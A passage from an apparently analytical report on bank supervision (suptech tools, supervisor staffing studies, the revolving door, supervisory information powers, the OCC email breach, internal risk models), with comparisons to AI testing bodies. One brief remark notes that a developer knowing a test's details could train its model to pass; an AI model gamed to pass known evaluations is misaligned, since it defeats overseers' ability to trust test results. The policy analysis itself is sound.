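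Placing specialists among supervisors should make the tools more relevant. The SEC's quantitative unit worked for the examiners and built NEAT around the records they collect. The financial regulator for Qatar's business centre goes further. Its officials say in the Central Banking interviews that the analytics team sits inside the supervisory division and makes up just under 10% of the division's staff, a share they expect to rise towards 15%. The team builds the tools and manages their content, while the IT department runs the platform.

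This arrangement leads to duplication, as with the SEC's regional record systems and Brazil's departmental calculators. Small teams also depend heavily on a few people. The SEC's original unit had eight people, so it would have lost a quarter of its expertise if two had left.

Most of these authorities have ended up with a mixture. The ECB borrows supervisors for its central teams, the Bank of England has had both a central team and one for supervision, and Brazil has put a committee above its departments. Where the specialists sit in the organisation probably matters less than whether a supervisor helps to design each tool and whether someone has the job of spreading it afterwards. No authority tried both arrangements on similar work and compared the results, so none of these histories is a proper test of this.

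### Building and buying

An authority can build its own tools and still buy much of the work. The ECB describes Athena and its other tools as its own, but it has relied on a lot of outside help. The ECB's *SupTech Digital Transformation Delivery and the Exploration, Prototyping, Deployment and Training* (2022), a notice of contract awards, lists agreements worth up to €227.5 million. Five suppliers, including IBM and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, share €210 million for digitising supervision. The other €17.5 million is for a group that finds start-ups and academics to build prototypes and provide training. The agreements were to run for four years, according to Global Government Forum's *ECB launches SupTech procurement*. These sums are ceilings for work that the ECB might order, so it could spend much less, but they still suggest that a small authority could not simply copy its programme.

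The SEC's two best-known systems show when it makes sense to buy software and when to build it. The SEC bought MIDAS, which processes data that exchanges sell to any customer and that a trading firm already knew how to handle. It built NEAT, which has to handle the records of whichever firm examiners are visiting and search them for violations of US securities law. Few other customers would want that, so vendors had little reason to make it.

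Buying a finished product may not save as much work as an authority expects. Officials at Peru's bank supervisor told Central Banking that the tools they had bought or assembled from public software needed extensive customisation before supervisors could use them. They also worried about depending on vendors. Brazil's central bank takes this into account by comparing the cost of ongoing licences with that of open-source software its own staff can maintain.

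WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* notes that the MIDAS purchase also attracted attention because the SEC had chosen a supplier under its own jurisdiction. Such a supplier might learn what the regulator can see and what it is looking for, and the regulator may find it awkward to punish a firm it depends on. The harm was probably limited in this case because the data were already on sale and the SEC did its own analysis. AI testing bodies should worry more, because the developers of frontier models are among the companies with the best tools for testing them, and a developer that knew the details of a test could train its model to pass.

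### Staff on loan

Authorities that can't hire enough specialists sometimes borrow them. The ECB borrows mainly from national supervisors, whose staff already know the work and can take what they learn back home. Borrowing from other public authorities creates few conflicts of interest, but it brings in little knowledge of how the industry uses technology.

The SEC's postings for Wall Street analysts were meant to bring in recent trading-desk knowledge of how traders behave and which data they use. But an official who expects to return to Wall Street within two years has a reason not to upset future employers, and leaves just as the experience becomes most useful.

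In a newer arrangement, companies lend staff for a single project. The World Economic Forum and the Cambridge SupTech Lab run a programme of short, remote secondments. Wellington and Resch, who work for the two organisers, describe two of them. In one, a team from Abhi, a Pakistani fintech company, worked with a central bank in the Middle East and designed a system that reads and summarises consumers' complaints in Arabic or English, including handwritten ones. In the other, Regnology studied how Mongolia's financial regulator works and wrote it a plan for adopting suptech.

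The plan gave priority to automated data reporting, and Regnology, which recommended it, sells regulatory reporting technology. The advice may well have been right, since the regulator was using Excel for core tasks and made few checks on its data. But authorities with few technical staff, which most need such help, are also poorly placed to tell good advice from a sales pitch. Abhi's design reduces one risk of relying on a vendor. All its parts are open source and run on the central bank's own computers, so the bank doesn't have to keep paying Abhi to use it.

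### Why pilots stall

Pilots often stall for reasons that have little to do with whether the software works. For example, supervisors can query Athena themselves, which they could not do with the board-minutes program that Prenio described.

The Middle Eastern complaints system is at the stage where many pilots stop. It can turn a complaint into a structured record within seconds, and the central bank is "exploring operational deployment". Before deployment, someone has to connect the system to the one staff use to handle complaints, check its mistakes in both languages and decide who is responsible when it misreads a complaint. A proof of concept doesn't cover this work, and the people who built the prototype may have gone back to their employer by the time it is needed.

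Even a tool with a permanent owner and plenty of money can be slow to catch on. The ECB is one of the world's best-resourced supervisors, and it built Heimdall for a task that makes up most of its supervisory decisions, yet the tool took more than a year after going live to come into widespread use. A government that funds a testing or data unit for only a year or two may therefore close it before anyone can tell whether its tools were any good.

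When Brazil's central bank budgets for a suptech tool, it includes money to train staff and to hire the data scientists and developers who will keep the tool running. One official explained that there is no point in buying state-of-the-art software that nobody is trained to operate or maintain.

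## Studies of supervisory staff: numbers, pay and moves to industry

A government deciding how many supervisors to employ needs to know what difference they make. Simply comparing closely watched banks with others gives the wrong answer, because supervisors spend the most time on the banks that worry them, so the most closely watched banks often look the worst. The best studies therefore compare banks that got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their health.

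### When the supervisors left Little Rock

In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The bank responsible for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas in September 1983, after decades of Texan lobbying. The move was hasty and the relocation packages were poor, so 37 of the 48 people in the supervision division resigned. Almost all who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Only two field supervisors remained, and they split nearly 500 thrifts between them.

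In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) treat this as a natural experiment. They use difference-in-differences, the same method as the Brazilian study of alerts, to compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere between the end of 1981 and mid-1985. Both groups had to obey the same rules, so the comparison separates the effect of supervision from that of regulation. The examiners who checked the thrifts' books were a separate staff and mostly stayed in their jobs, but the disruption affected them too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28%, and many of those that took place lasted only part of a day.

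New laws had recently let thrifts put more money into commercial property and construction, which were riskier than home loans and unfamiliar to most of their managers. After the supervisors left, the share of assets in such investments rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the district than elsewhere, and the gap passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster. Their reported capital ratios improved slightly, but only because they relied more on accounting items that inflated the figures. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets relative to other thrifts.

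The extra risk-taking stopped in early 1986, when other districts lent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive examinations. For many thrifts, this was their first full examination in two or three years. Largely because of the findings, staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

Falling oil prices are the obvious alternative explanation, because Texas and Louisiana depended heavily on oil. Kandrac and Schlusche deal with this well. They found the same pattern when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil, and when they left out Texas. They also found no similar increase in risk at commercial banks in the same places, which had different supervisors.

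Their estimates of the eventual damage are less certain. They calculate that the lapse raised thrifts' chance of failing by about 5 percentage points, causing about 24 extra failures and costing the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They call this calculation naive. They also seem to have reached the figure of 24 by applying the 5-point increase to all of the district's thrifts, although their main analysis covers only the 170 or so with federal charters.

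The study is strong evidence that having almost no supervisors is dangerous, at least when firms have little capital and new freedoms. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of losing one supervisor in ten. Kandrac and Schlusche acknowledge that earlier research found no link between the number of examiners and how lenient a regulator was.

### More hours and stricter examiners

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, study smaller differences in attention. The Federal Reserve divides the United States into 12 districts whose boundaries date from the 1910s, and each district's Reserve Bank supervises the bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) based there. A company can be one of the largest in the St Louis district but would rank far lower in New York. The researchers used confidential records of supervisors' working hours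 from 2006 to 2014 and found that companies among or close to the five largest in their district received at least twice as many hours as their size, complexity and risk would predict.

They then matched each top-ranked company with two similar ones that ranked lower in other districts, and compared the groups from 1991 to 2014. The top-ranked companies had about 25% fewer troubled loans, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak. Their earnings were much steadier, with a standard deviation about 60% of their matches'. The difference was largest when the industry was doing badly. The top-ranked companies were just as profitable and grew just as fast, so closer supervision didn't seem to hurt their business.

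Being a leading local bank may bring loyal depositors or weaker competition, which could also make earnings steadier. Hirtle and colleagues matched companies on market share to reduce this problem, but they accept that it could still explain part of the result. The comparison also leaves out the very largest banks, because no lower-ranked company elsewhere resembles them. This makes the findings harder to apply to AI, where a handful of very large developers matter most.

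Stricter supervision can be followed by more bank failures. *Supervising Failing Banks*, by Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), studies American banks that alternate between federal examiners and state examiners, who tend to be more lenient. Some of these banks happened to have federal examiners early in the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors were soon too busy to look hard at banks they had not already marked as troubled, so the early difference in strictness persisted. The banks under stricter supervision admitted more losses, paid out less in dividends and were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, in a sample where 3.4% of banks failed.

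A lack of supervision led to more bank failures in Little Rock, but in 2008 strict supervision also led to more failures. The two results are compatible because supervisors usually decide when a bank closes. Strict supervisors shut insolvent banks about a year sooner, and the insurance fund lost less money on them. Strict supervision also reduced lending during the crisis, including types of loans that performed relatively well. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of whether a supervisor is doing its job, and the number of AI models blocked or delayed would have the same flaw.

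Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, looks at this research more broadly in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* He concludes that supervision has probably made banks safer, although the studies address different questions and don't all agree. Most of the researchers work for banking agencies, since few outsiders can get the confidential data. These include everyone who wrote the Little Rock and district-ranking studies. Their methods look sound, but outsiders can't easily check results based on confidential records.

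### Two theories of the revolving door

Staff who leave a regulator often join the industry it oversees. Many critics of this revolving door think that officials go easy on firms in the hope of a job, a theory that economists call "rent seeking" or "quid pro quo". The rival theory, called "human capital" or "regulatory schooling", is that firms hire former officials for their expertise. If so, an ambitious official has reason to work hard, learn the rules and build a reputation for toughness. Hiring for expertise could also do harm, because officials would gain from rules so complicated that firms have to hire someone who understands them.

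The two theories make opposite predictions about several things that researchers can observe.

| What researchers observe | If officials go easy to win jobs | If officials build skills and reputations |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to industry when enforcement is heavy | Fewer | More, with more people also joining the regulator |
| Cases run by lawyers who later join private law firms | Lower damages, fewer charges against chief executives | Higher damages, more such charges |
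| Rules made by agencies whose staff protect their chances of an outside job | Fewer and lighter | More and heavier |

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) tested the first prediction with about 34,000 CVs of people who had worked for a US bank regulator, taken from a professional networking site. More people joined the regulators, and more left them for the private sector, when and where regulators took more severe action, such as ordering banks to stop unsafe practices. This fits the skills theory better. But the researchers call the test somewhat naive, and it doesn't show that the people who left had been tough themselves. A bank in trouble with its regulator has good reason to hire a former official, however that official behaved in office.

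The CVs also show that regulators have trouble keeping staff. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Better-educated staff left sooner. Some of the decline may not be real, because the researchers collected the CVs in 2013 and people tend to drop short, early jobs from their CVs as they get older. The sample also includes Federal Reserve employees who had nothing to do with supervision. Regulators still had less turnover than the private sector. Moves between regulators and private employers, in both directions, came to about 9% of the sample a year, while about 20% of comparable private-sector workers changed jobs.

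In the best-known study of SEC staff, *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness in each case by the damages, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. They ignored whether the SEC won, because 93% of cases settled.

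SEC lawyers who left for private firms had won higher damages in cases that involved damages, but otherwise differed little from their colleagues. The results were clearest for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, who should have been the most tempted to be lenient. They had been tougher on all three measures. Lawyers who joined a firm in the top quarter for SEC work had won 28% higher damages than those who joined a middling firm. However, lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, had weaker results on some measures if they later joined such firms, as did lawyers who joined firms with many SEC alumni.

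These cases had all reached court, but the easiest way to do a company a favour is not to bring a case. The SEC doesn't publish the names of companies that it investigates without taking action, so deHaan and colleagues couldn't test for this directly. They looked at cases with heavy media coverage, which would have been hard to drop quietly, and found no sign of leniency in them. An investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found former SEC staff in contact with current staff long before investigations reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on the SEC's revolving door inconclusive.

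The study is also less reassuring about AI testers than about SEC lawyers. Most of the lawyers who left the SEC went to law firms, not to the companies they had sued. A law firm that defends companies benefits when the SEC is aggressive, because its clients then need more help. An AI tester may hope to be hired by the developer whose model they are testing, and that developer has less to gain from a tough tester.

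### Staff who turn down pay rises

Payroll records provide the best evidence that officials think about outside jobs while still in government. American law bars senior federal staff from contacting their old agency on behalf of others for a year after they leave, but only if their basic salary reaches a set threshold. Officials who want to avoid the ban can therefore keep their salary just below that threshold.

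In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) examined the records of 22 million federal employees and found suspicious clusters of salaries just under the threshold at 35 agencies. An estimated 31% of the staff within range of the threshold there were holding their pay down, some by turning down promotions, and giving up about $11,000 a year each. The SEC provides a check, since its staff were exempt from the ban until 2013 and the clustering there appeared only after the exemption ended.

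This is convincing evidence that the prospect of an outside job influences officials' career decisions, but much weaker evidence that they go easy on firms. The agencies where staff clustered below the threshold did impose fewer and less burdensome rules, as the leniency theory predicts. But these agencies differ from others in many ways, and the researchers point out that whatever leads staff to stay below the threshold could also explain the lighter rules. The researchers also measured rules and paperwork, not how officials treat a particular firm. An official could write light rules and still enforce them strictly, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the one about SEC lawyers.

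Financial firms value former regulators. Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that the number of top executives with regulatory experience per firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015. A firm's shares gained an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire. Investors may have valued the hire's expertise or influence, but the gain doesn't show which.

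Researchers disagree about whether restrictions on leaving would put people off joining. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a warning from Lucca and colleagues that limits on such moves could make it even harder to attract and keep good people. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate with an economic model that abolishing the one-year ban would raise recruitment by only 0.1%. Their 2023 paper estimates that it would also increase leniency by 1.3%, but Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, a summary of the same research, puts that increase at almost 3%.

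The recruitment estimate is an average over a very varied federal workforce. A machine-learning specialist with several job offers would probably care much more about a ban than a typical civil servant does, particularly if it barred them from working for a developer at all. For an agency that needs such specialists, a long ban on employment is riskier than a short ban on contacting former colleagues, which seems fairly safe.

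### Special pay scales and fees from banks

Financial regulators have some protection from the pay limits and budget fights that other public bodies face. In 1989, in response to the thrift crisis, Congress let the main federal bank regulators set salaries outside the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants. It also told them to keep their pay comparable so they wouldn't compete with each other for staff. Congress gave the SEC similar freedom in 2002. General Schedule salaries are capped at just under $200,000 in 2026, but the exempt agencies can pay scarce specialists more.

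Higher pay hasn't solved the problem of keeping staff. Lucca and colleagues found that retention fell in the two decades after the 1989 law. The fall might have been steeper without the law, since pay in finance was also rising, but none of these studies isolates the effect of the special pay scales.

Freedom to set pay is also of limited use to an agency that doesn't control its budget. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees on those banks and doesn't need Congress to approve its funding each year. The SEC does need that approval, even though it collects fees on share trades, so it can offer good salaries but can't decide alone how many people to hire.

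The ECB charges banks for the cost of its banking supervision, using a formula based on their size and risk. These fees have recently exceeded €600 million a year. Even if the ECB spent the full amount of its technology contracts, they would cost less than a tenth of that each year.

A regulator funded by banks may try to please them, which is the usual objection to such funding. The danger is greatest where a bank can take its fees elsewhere. An American bank can switch between a national charter, which puts it under the OCC, and a state one. Hirtle and colleagues cite research showing that banks typically get a better rating from their new supervisor after switching. A large euro-area bank can't change supervisors without leaving the ECB's jurisdiction, and it can't refuse to pay. So compulsory fees, set by a formula and paid to the only available supervisor, should give firms much less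 influence than fees that regulators have to compete for.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that agencies where staff held down their own pay tended to have more freedom to charge fees and manage their personnel. This is only a correlation, but the independence that helps an agency recruit may also make its staff more attractive to industry.

On the other hand, the Little Rock supervisors worked for an institution that the thrifts owned, which is a more obvious conflict of interest than any fee. They still seem to have restrained the thrifts a good deal, judging by what happened after they left. Industry money doesn't automatically make supervision worthless, which matters for later proposals to charge AI developers for their own oversight.

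Independent funding doesn't protect supervisors from their own leaders either. The Federal Reserve funds itself without an annual vote in Congress, yet the press reported in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision staff by 30%. Tarullo cites the report as an example of agency leaders choosing lighter supervision. The Little Rock study can't predict the effect of this cut because it covers a far larger loss, of all but two field supervisors. Any extra risk that banks take as a result of the cut may not become visible for several years.

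## Legal powers and data channels: how supervisors get to see inside banks

Even a well-staffed authority may learn little if its supervisors cannot see banks' records. In the United States, the euro area and Britain, the law lets supervisors demand almost anything a bank has written down. But most of what they know comes from routine reports and meetings, so how much they learn also depends on how the data reach them and whether banks trust them to keep information confidential.

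### What the law lets supervisors demand

The American power has the broadest wording. govinfo's *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* reproduces a statute dating back to 1864 that requires the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, to appoint examiners for national banks. Each examiner can "make a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Because the statute doesn't list particular records, it covers emails and risk models, which didn't exist in 1864. In 1933 Congress extended examinations to a bank's affiliates (companies under common ownership) so that examiners could see how the bank dealt with them.

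The Single Supervisory Mechanism Regulation of 2013 sets out the ECB's powers in more detail. The ECB can require "all information that is necessary" for its tasks from banks, their parent companies, their staff and the firms to which they have outsourced work. None of them can withhold it on grounds of professional secrecy. Officials can copy a bank's books and records and ask its staff for explanations. They can also inspect its premises, without warning if the inspection requires it.

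Britain has two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, either can require a firm to hand over specified information or documents within a reasonable time. An officer with written authorisation can require the firm to hand them over without delay. The regulator can choose the format and insist that the firm verify the information. The main limit is that the regulator must reasonably need the material for its work. The power also covers other companies in the same group and firms that used to be authorised.

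### Reports by skilled persons

British regulators can also order a report on a bank from a "skilled person", typically an accounting or consulting firm. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the regulator can appoint this expert itself or tell the bank to appoint one the regulator has nominated or approved. The bank and its service providers must give the expert reasonable help, and the regulator can get a court order if they don't.

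The FCA's *SUP 5.3 Policy on the use of skilled persons* lists four uses for these reports: diagnosing risks, monitoring them, preventing harm and putting it right. According to its *Skilled person reports 2025/26*, the FCA used the power 31 times that year. Twelve of the reviews were about financial crime, and only one was mainly about technology and information management. The firms under review paid for the 19 reviews completed during the year, which cost £47.6 million in total, or £2.5 million on average.

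This arrangement lets a regulator use experts it doesn't employ. They may not be fully independent, because the regulated firm appointed the expert in 26 of the 31 cases, and a consultancy that hopes for more work from banks has a reason to soften its criticism. But the FCA sets the scope of every review, and a consultancy that produces a weak report may not get its approval next time. Just 11 firms carried out all 31 reviews, so they should value the FCA's good opinion.

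### What happens when a firm refuses

In Britain, the Act sets out what happens when a firm refuses to comply in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations*. The regulator certifies the refusal to a court, which can treat the firm and its directors as if they were in contempt of court if the firm has no reasonable excuse. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the regulator information that is false in an important way can go to prison for up to two years. The same maximum applies to anyone who destroys or hides documents to keep them from an investigation.

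This procedure can be slow. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Neville Registrars Ltd* (The National Archives), an FCA investigator demanded information from a company in April 2018, and a second investigator replaced that demand with a new one in October. The FCA issued its certificate of non-compliance in March 2019, almost 11 months after the first demand. That delay may be acceptable in an inquiry into past conduct, but a bank in trouble can collapse in much less time.

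In the United States, if a bank's affiliate refuses to let examiners in, the bank can be fined up to $5,000 a day or lose its legal right to operate. The fine is trivial for a large bank, but losing the right to operate would destroy it. Tarullo explains that the OCC had a similar problem for much of its history, because its main legal power was to close a bank. It could do this only if the bank had broken the law, and a closure could deprive a community of credit. Congress later added milder penalties. In 1966 it let agencies order banks to stop unsafe practices and remove the officials responsible, and in 1978 it let them impose fines.

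American supervisors also have less direct ways to apply pressure. They can withhold approval for a merger, which Tarullo thinks makes banks unusually quick to fix problems, since many mergers are urgent. If a bank hasn't dealt with the recommendations from its examination within 120 days, the Comptroller can publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice.

If a bank tries to block an ECB inspection, national authorities must help, if necessary by sealing its premises and records. Some countries require a judge to approve such measures. The judge can check that they are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't demand the ECB's file or question whether the inspection is necessary. A bank is therefore unlikely to delay an inspection for long by going to a national court.

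### Teams that follow one bank

A large bank produces far more documents than its supervisors could read. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach et al., 2017), a paper by New York Fed economists, describes how the Federal Reserve handles this. In 2014, the Fed had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest and most important bank holding companies. Each company sends its team daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports on its business lines and risks, and the team spends most of its time reviewing them.

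The teams also meet regularly with people at the bank, from directors to specialists. A supervisor might ask, "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" The answer can show whether anyone argued against the decision, which no standard report would reveal. Teams mostly judge how well the bank manages its own risks. They examine the underlying data when a subject is especially important or the bank's explanation seems inadequate.

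A dedicated team gets to know a bank's systems and people better than a visiting inspector can. Both sides also know they will deal with each other for years, so a bank that hides something can expect a much more thorough examination, and a supervisor who makes pointless demands will probably get less help next time. According to Tarullo, most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but banks usually act on it anyway. The danger is that supervisors who spend years with one bank may start to share its view of its own risks.

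The teams are also expensive. Eight teams of 15 to 20 total 120 to 160 people, so an authority can afford dedicated teams for only a few firms. The FCA likewise assigns them to the firms that could do the most harm to consumers and markets, and supervises most of the others in groups with similar business models. A dedicated team doesn't have to work in the bank's offices. The OCC has traditionally stationed examiners at large banks, while British regulators mostly have not.

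### Why banks confide in supervisors

Banks can be more open with supervisors if they know what they say will stay private. News that a supervisor doubts a bank's health could lead depositors to withdraw their money. American agencies therefore treat examination reports and ratings as confidential supervisory information, which the bank itself generally can't publish. Federal law also lets a bank show its supervisor a document covered by lawyer-client privilege without losing that privilege against anyone else. In Britain, a regulator's employee who discloses a firm's confidential information without legal permission commits a crime. Under the EU regulation, people who give information to the ECB aren't treated as breaching professional secrecy.

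Secrecy also makes it harder to hold supervisors to account. Tarullo argues that Congress and the public have trouble monitoring bank supervisors, and that even agency heads have trouble monitoring their own staff. If a supervisor misses a serious problem, outsiders may find out only after the bank has failed.

### Pushing and pulling data

Most supervisory data reach authorities through fixed templates. The authority defines a form, and each bank fills it in and sends it on a set date, an arrangement known as "data push". Templates make banks easy to compare, but they collect only the data their designers thought to ask for. If the authority wants the same loans broken down differently, it has to send a special request or change the form, and every bank must then rework its systems.

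Austria and Rwanda have tried different solutions, which Broeders and Prenio (2018) describe in *Innovative technology in financial supervision (suptech)*. Austria's largest banking groups jointly own a company that runs a reporting platform. Each bank loads detailed data on its loans and other contracts once, in a common format. The platform then applies the same rules to every bank's data and sends the results to the central bank. Banks don't each have to write software for every new report, and the platform removes the inconsistency that came from banks interpreting the rules separately. But it works only if most of the big banks agree on a common format and share the cost, which is probably easier in a country where a few groups hold most of the market.

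Rwanda's central bank uses "data pull", in which its own system extracts data directly from the computers of more than 600 banks, insurers, mobile-money operators and other institutions, daily in most cases and every 15 minutes in some. This gives the central bank fresh, detailed data that institutions have had little chance to tidy up. But the central bank has to make sense of records from hundreds of different systems, which is work that banks do elsewhere, and it holds a great deal of sensitive information in one place.

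From 2017, Britain's FCA and the Bank of England tested a third idea, which was to write reporting rules as code that could run on a bank's own records. Suppose a regulator wants the total of all home loans worth more than 90% of the property's value. Normally, staff at each bank read the rule, decide what "value" means, find the figures and fill in a form. With machine-readable rules, the regulator's code would do the calculation at every bank, and changing the rule would only require changing the code.

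The trials produced working prototypes, but the regulators never made this the normal way to report. The code works only if every bank labels its data the same way. Banks' records were nowhere near that consistent, and they were often spread across old systems from past mergers. Banks would also have had to pay to convert their data, and someone would have had to take responsibility for mistakes in the code. In 2021 the regulators began a joint programme with the industry that put more emphasis on common definitions and clearer instructions, which the code would have needed anyway.

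### The breach at the Comptroller's office

Any authority that collects sensitive data becomes a target for hackers. On April 8, 2025, the OCC (2025) told Congress that someone had broken into its email. The intruder had access to executives' and other employees' messages and attachments, which included "highly sensitive information relating to the financial condition" of banks that the agency used in its examinations. The intruder used a service account (normally a login for software) with administrator privileges. S&P Global reports that the breach lasted from May 2023 to February 2025.

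The OCC learned of the intruder from Microsoft, which noticed the unusual activity and warned the agency on February 11, 2025. The OCC disabled the account the next day and issued a public notice on February 26, but did not classify the breach as a major incident until April. Hackers had spied on more than 100 accounts, according to *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025). *Financial Groups Urge Administration to Address Pattern of Data Security Lapses*, from SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, puts the number of exposed messages at over 148,000.

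In response, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of New York Mellon and Bank of America paused at least some electronic sharing with the OCC, according to press reports. Citi did not, because it hadn't been emailing classified information, a source told Banking Dive. American Banker's *Bank groups warn of regulators' cybersecurity weaknesses* explains that firms had activated their third-party risk procedures. They treated their supervisor much as they would treat a supplier with poor security. The banks were still legally required to provide information and could deliver it on paper or flash drives, though more slowly.

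In a letter to bank chief executives on April 14, the OCC (2025) said it had responded to the breach by resetting every login credential in its Microsoft system and tightening its oversight of the contractor that managed its email. It had also asked outside security firms to examine BankNet and Large File Transfer, two systems that banks use to send it supervisory information. Soon after disclosing the breach, it gave its head of technology and security a seat on its executive committee, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Combines Supervision Activities and Elevates Information Technology and Security*. The acting Comptroller admitted that "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to the breach and referred to missed internal findings, which suggests the agency had some warning of its weaknesses.

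In February 2026 an outside researcher found a flaw in BankNet and related systems, including Large File Transfer, and reported it under the OCC's disclosure policy. The OCC (2026) fixed the flaw the next day and suspended the affected systems while it investigated. After reviewing months of activity logs, the OCC (2026) concluded that only the researcher had got in during the period it examined and that nobody had taken any data. The outcome was much better than in the email breach, but the agency had sent these systems for expert review less than a year earlier.

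Banks also used the breach to argue for lasting changes. In June 2025, SIFMA and other trade groups wrote to the Treasury Secretary, asking that agencies meet security standards similar to those for banks. They also wanted firms to be able to keep sensitive data in their own secure systems, according to Orrick's *Financial services industry trade groups pen letter to Treasury Secretary Bessent* (2025). SIFMA's *Joint Trades Regulator Data Security Letter* (2025) also criticises the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose inspector general had found that the bureau lacked controls to limit access to confidential supervisory information.

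Banks have an interest in supervisors holding less information, but the argument is still good. If officials examine a sensitive document on the bank's own system, there is one fewer copy to steal. However, officials would find it harder to combine data from many banks, as Brazil's early-warning application does, and a bank could see exactly which files interested them. It probably makes sense to inspect the most sensitive material, such as a bank's security plans, in place, and to keep collecting the standard figures needed for comparisons.

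American agencies have since moved closer to the banks' position. In July 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation announced tighter procedures for reviewing highly sensitive information during examinations. They also promised to tell banks quickly about any potential or confirmed leak, and SIFMA (2026) welcomed both measures.

### Knowing what to ask for

British regulators can demand "specified information", but officials have to know what to ask for. This is harder in banking than in many other industries. As Tarullo points out, an environmental agency can measure how much pollution a factory emits, but nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure. Supervisors have to infer it from things like how carefully the bank checks borrowers and whether the property behind its loans has lost value. An outside investor might see only how much a bank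 has lent against commercial property. A supervisor can open the loan files, but has to choose the right ones and recognise careless lending in them.

Supervisors also depend heavily on the bank to guide them through its records. Even a team of 20 can't read everything, so it relies on reports and summaries the bank's staff prepare. A bank can answer every question truthfully and still leave its supervisors with the wrong impression if they don't know what to ask next. Hiring a skilled person solves only part of this problem, because the regulator sets the scope of the review and so must already have some idea of what is wrong.

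An agency can try to make up for uneven skill by giving its examiners detailed procedures. Tarullo warns that this may discourage them from using their judgement, which is the main reason for having supervisors as well as rules. An examiner who has to complete a long checklist has less time to follow up an odd answer, and less reason to do so if managers check only that the list is complete.

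## Independent tests of banks' own risk models

Supervisors find it hardest to know what to ask about a bank's internal models. Since 2007, many large banks have used these models to help set how much capital they must hold. Supervisors have to approve the models, but the banks design them, and a bank saves money if its model shows less risk. According to *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021), many banks have more than 100 of these models.

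An AI developer that evaluates its own model before release has much the same conflict of interest. Financial supervisors have had nearly two decades to learn how serious this conflict is and to try different ways of checking firms' answers.

### How an internal model sets capital

For each loan, an internal model estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, the share of the money the bank would then lose (the loss given default) and the amount the borrower would owe at that point (the exposure). Multiplying them gives the loss the bank should expect in an average year:

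Expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Suppose a bank lends a large company €100 million for a year. If the probability of default is 2% and the loss given default is 40%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.4 × €100 million, or €800,000. If the bank puts the probability at 1% instead, the expected loss halves to €400,000, although nothing about the company has changed.

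The capital requirement falls by less than half because capital has to cover very bad years, not just average ones. Basel II, the international agreement that introduced this system, uses a formula to convert the ordinary default probability into the probability in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. The capital requirement is the difference between the two probabilities, times the loss given default and the exposure. For this loan, the formula turns 2% into about 19%, so the bank needs 0.17 × 0.4 × €100 million, or €6.8 million. It turns 1% into about 14%, so the requirement falls to €5.2 million. Halving the default probability therefore saves the bank nearly a quarter of the capital. For a very safe borrower, changing the probability from 0.1% to 0.05% would save about 40%.

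A supervisor can't tell from a single loan which number was right, since the company either defaults or it doesn't. Among a thousand similar loans, about 20 should default in an average year if the probability is 2%, and about ten if it is 1%. But if ten default, the bank's estimate of 1% may be right, or the economy may just have had a good year. It can take many years of data, including some bad years, to find out which.

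### Evidence that banks understate their risks

German banks moved to the new system one loan portfolio at a time, because supervisors approved each model only once they felt comfortable with it. For several years, a bank's own estimate of default risk could therefore affect its capital requirement for some loans but not others. Behn and colleagues compared the two groups of loans using the German central bank's records up to 2012.

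Their best comparison uses companies that borrowed from two such banks, one of which had already moved its loan to the new system while the other had not yet done so. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it affected capital, which was enough to cut the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

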